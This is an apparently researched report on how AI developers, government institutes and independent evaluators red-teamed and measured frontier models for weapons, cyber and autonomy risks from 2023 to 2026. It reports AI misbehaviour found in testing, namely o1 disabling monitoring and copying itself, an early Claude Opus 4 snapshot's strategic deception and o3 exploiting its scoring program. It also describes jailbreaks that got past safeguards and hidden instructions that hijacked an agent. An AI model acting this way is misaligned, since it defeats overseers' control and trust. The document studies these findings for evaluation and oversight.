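Blind users' needs complicated the policy on faces. Be My Eyes tried GPT-4V in an app that describes photographs, first with nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people and eventually with 16,000. Many wanted descriptions of people, including friends, relatives and themselves. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone. A tester looking for privacy violations might have recommended refusing all such requests, and a model that did so would have scored well on a test that counted only refusals.

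### A model that copied the user's voice

GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, could listen and speak as well as handle text and images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers tested it between early March and late June. Together they spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries, a much wider range of backgrounds than GPT-4's testers had. The 26 fields of expertise they reported match the list in OpenAI's announcement of the Red Teaming Network, in the same order. This suggests that they chose from that list instead of using their own words.

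GPT-4o's testing had four phases. Ten people began with an early version that could handle only a single exchange. Thirty then tried a version that had some safeguards and allowed longer conversations, and 65 tested a later one with better safeguards. In the final phase, 65 people talked to near-final versions through the iPhone app, as a customer would. GPT-4o's testers could therefore say more about the product people would use than GPT-4's outside testers, who had mostly seen early or unfinished versions.

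During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice in its answers without being asked. OpenAI already knew that criminals could use copied voices for fraud, but in this case an ordinary conversation could produce a copy by accident. A test that examined only the words of the answer would have missed it.

OpenAI trained the model to speak in voices recorded by actors, and built a classifier to check the model's speech against those voices as it spoke. If they did not match, the system cut off the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. About 4% of its alarms in English were false, and about 5% in other languages. The model could still imitate a user, so protection depended on the classifier working as well in real conversations as in the tests.

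Ahmad and colleagues say the red team's recordings also helped OpenAI check whether the model served different speakers equally well, because the recordings included many voices and accents. Staff used a text-to-speech program to convert existing written tests to audio. This saved them from writing new tests, but a synthetic voice is usually clearer than a person calling from a noisy street. Testers had seen some signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged that the converted tests might not capture such conditions.

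OpenAI left some findings unscored. In early testing, some people spoke to the model as though they had formed a bond with it, saying, for example, "This is our last day together." The company thought these remarks seemed harmless but called for research over a longer period and with more varied users. A red teamer might spend only a few hours with the model, which is too short to observe dependence that may take months to develop.

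### Six limits and OpenAI's replies

By November 2024 OpenAI had enough experience with these methods to describe their weaknesses. Ahmad and colleagues list six, with remedies for most of them:

- **Results go out of date.** Companies often change models after testing. Readers should take this into account and not treat red teaming as a complete assessment.
- **Testing is expensive.** Smaller organisations may be unable to afford it on this scale. Turning the findings into reusable tests gets more value from each campaign.
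- **The work can harm testers.** They have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, which may be especially hard on people from marginalised groups. Developers should offer mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.
- **Findings can help attackers.** A report may reveal a jailbreak that few people know. Developers need to control access to such information and disclose it responsibly.
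- **Testers get a head start.** Early access may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. Ahmad and colleagues say that this "needs addressing" but do not say how.
- **Fewer people can judge better models.** Testers need more knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer, and more effort to get one.

The paper suggests addressing the last problem and some of the others with automated red teaming, which could leave human experts more time for the areas where they are most valuable. OpenAI described a new automated method on the same day. One model generates goals an attacker might have, such as getting instructions for stealing a car, and another learns to make ChatGPT meet them. The attacking model earns one reward for succeeding and another for trying something different from its earlier attacks. The second reward addresses the problem DeepMind had in 2022, when its most successful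 attacking model kept asking about being invisible. The method does less to relieve the shortage of expert judges, because somebody still has to know whether a technical answer is correct.

Reusable tests have been proposed to reduce costs, but like benchmarks, they can miss harms that nobody has thought of yet.

### Categories with thresholds

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks discovered. OpenAI already had thresholds, but it had specified them itself in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. The framework set rules for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people.

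The framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without human help. OpenAI would rate each as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated low for persuasion would be about as persuasive as a poor-quality article, while one rated medium could match an ordinary newspaper opinion piece. A model rated high would be comparable to someone able to change opinion across a country, and one rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

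OpenAI could release a model only if every category was rated medium or below after mitigations, and could develop it further only if every category was rated high or below. A red teamer's finding about bias, privacy or legal advice could still lead to a new policy or test, but no score in those areas could block a release under this framework.

OpenAI described its four categories as the minimum set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns". Aleksander Madry, the head of its Preparedness team, had listed the same four in a statement to the US Senate while the company was still drafting the framework. Outside experts could contribute evidence and help design tests, but they had no vote. A Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company made recommendations. The chief executive or someone he designated made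 the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

OpenAI's persuasion tests of GPT-4o show how a risk category became a rating. OpenAI compared how much the model's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions with how much articles by professional writers did. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. To test speech, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. The model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, little of either effect remained.

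OpenAI rated GPT-4o's speech low and its text just inside medium, using thresholds it had set in advance. It rated all the other categories low. The framework used the highest category as the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium and OpenAI was free to release it.

### What OpenAI dropped in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracked. It was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

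| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or below after mitigations | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model with high capability |
| Less developed risks | A search for "unknown unknowns" | Five research categories, without the full requirements |
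| Safety drills | At least once a year | Lower priority than continuous red teaming |
| Final decision | OpenAI's leadership, subject to the board | OpenAI's leadership, subject to the board |

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories, partly because it could not fully study them without classified information. It split model autonomy into three parts and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category. It dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no practical part in the work.

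The company also stopped checking safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. It now called this method "flawed" and planned to test each safeguard separately. That seems an improvement, since a model trained to refuse can do badly on a capability test and still have the ability, which someone could access with a good jailbreak.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) of Fortune described the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objected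 that society could not be expected to cope with persuasion at the old critical level.

Removing persuasion is easier to defend for the kind OpenAI had measured than for the kind it had feared. A model that writes an average opinion piece is unlikely to cause thousands of deaths. But in 2023 the company had described critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which could surely meet the new definition of severe harm. Measurement was not an obvious obstacle either, since OpenAI had just measured persuasion in thousands of people.

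The revision also changed the experts' role. In the process that Ahmad and colleagues describe, experts explore a model first and staff then build tests from their findings. Under the 2025 framework, every model it covers first goes through automated tests, which domain experts may have helped to write. Expert red teaming is part of the "deep dives" that the Safety Advisory Group can request when it wants more evidence. OpenAI cited the pace of new releases as a reason for relying more on automated testing. It would also work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it judged that a release warranted it.

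OpenAI consulted outside specialists on these changes and based the five criteria partly on Meta's framework, but it made the changes through its own procedures. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed changes to OpenAI's framework, and leadership made the final decision unless the board intervened. Leadership could also act without the group.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model with critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might already have reached it. By then the company was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after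 the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold and was the first model it had placed at the critical level in any category.

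## Measuring biological and nuclear risk with specialists, 2023 to 2026

A company that bases release decisions on weapons risk needs to know how much a model would help someone build a weapon. From 2023, developers and outside researchers tried to measure this help more carefully than GPT-4's testers had, mostly in biology.

### 150 hours with biosecurity experts

In the first half of 2023, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing what information Anthropic's model could give about biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). They used a secure connection to a version without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools. Anthropic wanted people with decades of experience in their field, but these experts still had to learn how to converse with a language model and jailbreak it.

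Anthropic and the experts began by building a threat model that defined which information was dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate the model's answers would need to be and how often it would need to get them right. Accuracy matters because one alarming answer is rarely enough to cause harm. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get ten steps in a row right only about 35% of the time.

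The experts found that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. This was uncommon in most of the areas they studied, but not all. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with using the internet alone, and could enable some otherwise impossible tasks. It thought these effects were probably small but growing quickly, and that the danger could become real within two to three years.

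Anthropic also found that changes to training reduced harmful answers, and that classifiers made it harder to collect linked pieces of expert-level information. It put both measures into its public model.

Anthropic called the detailed findings "highly sensitive" and published no scores, sample answers or list of the areas that worried the experts. It briefed governments and other AI developers instead. The secrecy is understandable, but it meant the public could not check the claim that the risk was small and growing. The testing also had no comparison group. The company listed a comparison with a search engine as an experiment it still wanted to run.

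### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers measure a language model's uplift by comparing two groups of people. Suppose 100 people attempt a task with only the internet and 20 succeed. Another 100 have the internet and the model, and 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or 1.5 when expressed as a ratio of the success rates. If 30 had succeeded in both groups, the uplift would be zero, even if the model's answers looked alarming. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that one group is unlikely to be much more skilled than the other.

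*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early comparison of this kind, which the research organisation RAND ran with models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models, which RAND called A and B. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours on the work over seven weeks.

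Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological and operational scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, which limits how much good logistics can make up for bad biology. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was about 2.37, compared with about 2.88 under an ordinary average.

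The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a language model 3.30. If the models had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with model A scored 0.12 higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with model B scored 0.56 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experts considered none of the plans satisfactory.

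The exercise had only four internet-only teams, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Mouton and colleagues thought who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. An extra team skilled in jailbreaking got the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers attributed its strong biology score mainly to careful reading of published research. Only four experts scored that team's plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

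RAND also tested the models with their safeguards on. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. The models might have been more helpful without the safeguards.

### OpenAI's trial with 100 people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists, who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version with its usual refusals.

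Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn the complete process for any one agent. The graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4.

On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 was associated with these increases in the average score:

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
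|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Participants with GPT-4 did not finish sooner than those without it. The red teamers who tested GPT-4 had sometimes saved several hours by using it, but the tasks in this trial took only 20 to 30 minutes each, so there was less time to save.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons across tasks, measures and groups. If a researcher makes 20 comparisons and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, one false alarm is expected on average even when there is no effect. To reduce this risk, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

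Picking the one favourable comparison after seeing the results would be bad practice. But OpenAI also argued that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while missing a real danger may be much worse in this field. Each group was split into halves of about 25 people, so the trial could detect only very large effects.

The biologists' larger gain may have come from knowing how to use GPT-4's answers better than the students did, or from using a version that did not refuse. The trial could not separate these explanations. OpenAI also did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. Its staff were surprised by how much dangerous information was already easy to find online, and suspected that laboratory access and expertise were bigger obstacles for attackers.

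Anthropic later used smaller trials to help assess new models. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* (2025) reports that in one trial, novices with the company's latest model did somewhat better than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

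The threshold for that trial was confusing. Anthropic treated a fivefold increase as a sign of significant additional risk, but the internet-only baseline was 25%. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times 25% is 125%. A result could reach that threshold only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not say whether they could.

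### A test written by virologists

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so specialists also wrote questions to test models without human participants. The best known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions.

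A typical question describes a laboratory experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test focuses on *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people usually learn from colleagues or experience and rarely write down. It covers methods that could be misused but leaves out openly hazardous material.

Expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. Models soon did much better. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models and found that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as the experts on the questions without pictures. Scores have continued to rise, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's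 system card for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Who took the test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | Ho and Berg |
| o3 (2025) | 44% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57.4% | *RSP Evaluations* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | About 54% | SecureBio |

Different organisations reported these scores, so small differences between models may reflect how each organisation ran the test. The gap between the models and the experts is too large to explain that way.

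The models' higher scores do not mean that they are better virologists, because the experts, who averaged 22.1% on the test, can also run experiments in a laboratory. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because written questions leave out much of what makes the real work difficult. They consider the virology test more informative than other common biology tests, but still doubt that it can show how much a model would help an amateur.

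Specialists also continued to question models directly. In April 2026, SecureBio had access to unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking to them. That was roughly a seventh of the time Anthropic's experts had spent on a much less capable model in 2023.

They noticed that the model sometimes refused a request, offered a safer alternative, and then included part of the answer to the original request. A count of refusals would miss this fault. SecureBio thought the model's tendency to withhold practical details would probably limit its help to novices, but that experienced people could still benefit from its high-level advice.

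SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals. It set a record on a test of evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, though the method it found would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for launch refused the task.

### Questions a company cannot mark

Anthropic could hire biology specialists who were free to discuss most of what they knew, but much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified. A company's staff may not know whether an answer about weapon design is correct, and the people who do know may be forbidden to tell them. OpenAI cited its need for classified information when it moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked categories in 2025.

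Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to assess Claude for nuclear risks. From 2024, government specialists red-teamed the model in a classified setting, so Anthropic had to rely on the government's judgement for anything its own staff were not cleared to see. In most of the other exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer could read the testers' findings and judge how serious they were.

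The partners also used some of this knowledge outside the classified setting. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from an ordinary one, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, and announced in August 2025 that it had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests. Experts' findings again became an automated check, although outsiders cannot examine the knowledge behind it.

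There is little public information about how AI models are tested for nuclear risk. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks, compared with about 12 pages on biological risks.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check experts' warnings against a good record of real ones. Mouton and colleagues found that only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used biological weapons, or about one in 5,800. A laboratory trial can at least test whether a model helps people do the practical work.

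*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

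The participants attempted five tasks based on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

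The other results were more favourable to the models:

- On growing human cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This narrowly missed statistical significance in the full sample, but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.
- The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.
- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.
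- An analysis combining all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so it included both a slight disadvantage and more than a doubling.

The researchers planned the combined analysis only after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. But the main comparison was also weak, because so few people finished. Given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

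Groups of this size could be too small to reveal a real benefit. Suppose a model raised a beginner's chance of success from 40% to 50% on each of three independent tasks. The chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4% to 12.5%. About five people would succeed in the group without the model and nine or ten in the group with it, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. They had identified a plausible danger, but they overestimated both success rates and expected a much larger benefit from the models than the trial found.

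An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the study and authorised its release. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had one representative on the board.

### Why high scores may not help beginners

A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to tell the model, whereas an expert who writes a test question has already done both. The beginner may also fail to recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

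Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. About 40% of the people given models never uploaded a picture to the model, even though many of the virology test's questions include one. More training might have helped, but people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

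Experienced people may gain more. In Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training wrote protocols. *RSP Evaluations* reports that the control group averaged 0.27 out of 1, while the highest average was 0.68, for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants who used Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors that could make a protocol fail, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. The trial did not test whether anyone could carry out the protocols.

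Some specialists think the existing evidence is alarming enough. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. RAND published both their paper and the 2024 exercise that found no significant effect. The newer paper concerns more capable models and relies on examples of what they can explain, whereas a laboratory trial measures whether people can act on such explanations.

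### How Anthropic set its thresholds

Anthropic adds safeguards without waiting for proof of uplift. It released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use CBRN weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it said that clearly ruling it out was "not possible" and called the decision precautionary. Ho and Berg did not think the existing tests were strong evidence that models could help amateurs build weapons, but largely agreed with the decision because the tests could not rule out that possibility either.

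This came less than two years after Anthropic warned that the danger might become real in two to three years. The timing fits the warning but only weakly confirms it, because Anthropic made both judgements and in the second said only that it could not rule out the risk.

By mid-2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making existing weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept its ASL-3 protections. It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

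These decisions are compatible with the weak laboratory results. Hong and colleagues tested beginners with models from 2025 and could not rule out a doubling of success on a typical task, so caution about CB-1 is still reasonable, especially with newer models. Their trial is even less useful for judging CB-2, because well-resourced attackers could hire trained scientists who would notice many of the mistakes that misled the beginners.

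As at OpenAI, outside specialists supplied evidence for these decisions, but the company set its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them.

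## Government institutes and independent evaluators, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI selected the people who tested GPT-4, and Anthropic selected the biosecurity experts who tested its model in 2023. Over the next year, developers also began to give government institutes and independent evaluation groups access to unreleased models, and these organisations assigned their own staff. They still needed the developer's permission to test a model before release, but they used their own tests and had their own views about which risks mattered.

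### A promise, then a duty to report

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external red teaming for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security, such as biological and cyber risks. They also promised to publish reports on significant new models. Eight more companies joined in September.

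The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best ones then available. Each company could still decide who its outside testers were, how long they had and what they could see.

The executive order of October 2023 made part of this promise mandatory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its red teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

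President Biden's executive order required red-teaming results regardless of who did the testing, so a company could comply without using outside testers. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The British and American institutes

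The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. The United States announced its own institute in the same week and placed it inside NIST, the standards agency.

Several leading developers agreed at the summit that governments should test their models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the UK institute access to do so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

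Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In August the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every company developing the most advanced models.

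The UK and US governments both removed "safety" from their institute's name in 2025. In February the UK institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation, and also gave the centre the task of assessing foreign AI systems.

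Governments were therefore choosing risk categories as well as companies, but ministers could change the list as easily as a company could. Bias had been a large part of the outside testing of DALL·E 2 and GPT-4, but after 2025, people worried about it could expect less help from either institute.

CAISI does not need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had no say in the choice of tests or in what was published. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

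### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes carried out their first joint pre-deployment evaluation on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They ran separate tests in four domains: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Their engineers and scientists had access to the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic the findings before the release.

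The institutes also tested the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, to estimate how much the new model added to what people could already use. In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it could run commands, see the results and try again.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
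| Public and private hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |

The third row measures improvement, not a success rate. The US institute set the scale so that 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched the best improvement by people.

Some of the differences are very small. On the US institute's hacking test of 40 challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The two institutes also disagreed about whether Sonnet was ahead at hacking, probably because they used different challenges. A developer that relied on only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about its model.

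In biology, the model did worse than human experts on most of the US institute's research questions. The exception was work with DNA and protein sequences. Giving the model access to bioinformatics software improved its results, so testing it without such tools would have underestimated its abilities.

The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them got the model to give answers it should have refused. The UK institute also routinely got past the model's safeguards. Both institutes tested only the safeguards built into the version they received, and both noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

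The institutes called their findings preliminary and said more time and resources could have broadened them. They did not say whether Anthropic should release the model, and the agreements gave them no power to stop it. They published their joint report on 19 November, four weeks after people began using the upgraded model. A similar test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. This time the new model clearly did better at hacking, solving 45% of the 40 public challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%.

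In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a computer for its user, and found two security flaws that seemed harmless separately. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent could, about half the time, take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

### METR and Apollo Research

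METR, a California non-profit, grew out of the team that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. It became a separate organisation in 2023 and mainly studies how well models can carry out long tasks without help. METR relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free model access and computing credits.

METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. It first times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has the model attempt the same tasks. The model's success rate usually falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to these results, which in simplified form is

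odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the odds on an eight-hour task are 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work reliably for two hours, or that it takes that long, since it may finish in minutes. METR has used mostly software tasks, and a model's horizon could be much shorter for work that is harder to specify or score.

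For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the kinds of autonomous behaviour it had considered. OpenAI included a summary of the evaluation in GPT-5's system card. OpenAI had let METR see some of the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, which helped METR judge whether the model might be hiding its abilities.

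As a condition of access, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed the approval requirement and noted that it had not accepted one for its other published reports. In 2019, OpenAI had kept similar but narrower control over its GPT-2 partners' papers.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, looks for *scheming*, where a model secretly pursues aims its developers or users do not share. Apollo started with charitable grants and has also taken paid evaluation work. Payment doesn't prove bias, but an evaluator that depends on contracts has more to lose by annoying a developer.

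Apollo tests models in invented situations. It gave o1 a goal and let the model find documents suggesting that its developers would interfere with that goal. When o1 believed it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing the goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of runs. When it learned that another model would replace it, it tried to copy itself in 2% of runs. OpenAI published these results in o1's system card, along with Apollo's view that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way. Because the situations were designed to provoke scheming, the percentages don't measure how often it would occur in ordinary use.

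Apollo's most critical published verdict was on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic reported the advice in its May 2025 system card and said it had since largely fixed the underlying problem. But Apollo's verdict applied only to the early snapshot, so readers had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the released model was better.

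### Weeks or days to test

OpenAI spent about six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was now giving staff and outside groups only days for some assessments. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also defended testing earlier snapshots, saying they were essentially the same as the released versions.

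METR reported that month that it had had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3, which it called a relatively short time. It could try only simple agent programs with the model, and thought that more work on these might have improved the results. Even so, METR found that o3 had tried to cheat in about 1% to 2% of its attempts at tasks, for example by exploiting the program that scored its work. A year later, SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5.

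Automation can speed up testing with a fixed set of questions, but it helps less when evaluators need to find out whether an agent failed because of a real weakness, a badly written prompt or a broken tool.

Earlier access would give evaluators more testing time without delaying the release, but they would spend more of it on early versions of the model. They could repeat the most important tests on the final version if the developer left time.

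### What the law requires

A company that breaks a promise may lose its reputation or its access to officials. Breaking a legal duty can lead to a fine. Most current arrangements for outside testing are still promises:

| Measure | Provision on outside testing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Adversarial testing, which the developer may do itself | Binding |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
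| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part | Binding |
| Executive order 14409 (2026) | Government access to some models for up to 30 days | Voluntary |
| White House accord (2026) | An external auditor for each company | Voluntary |
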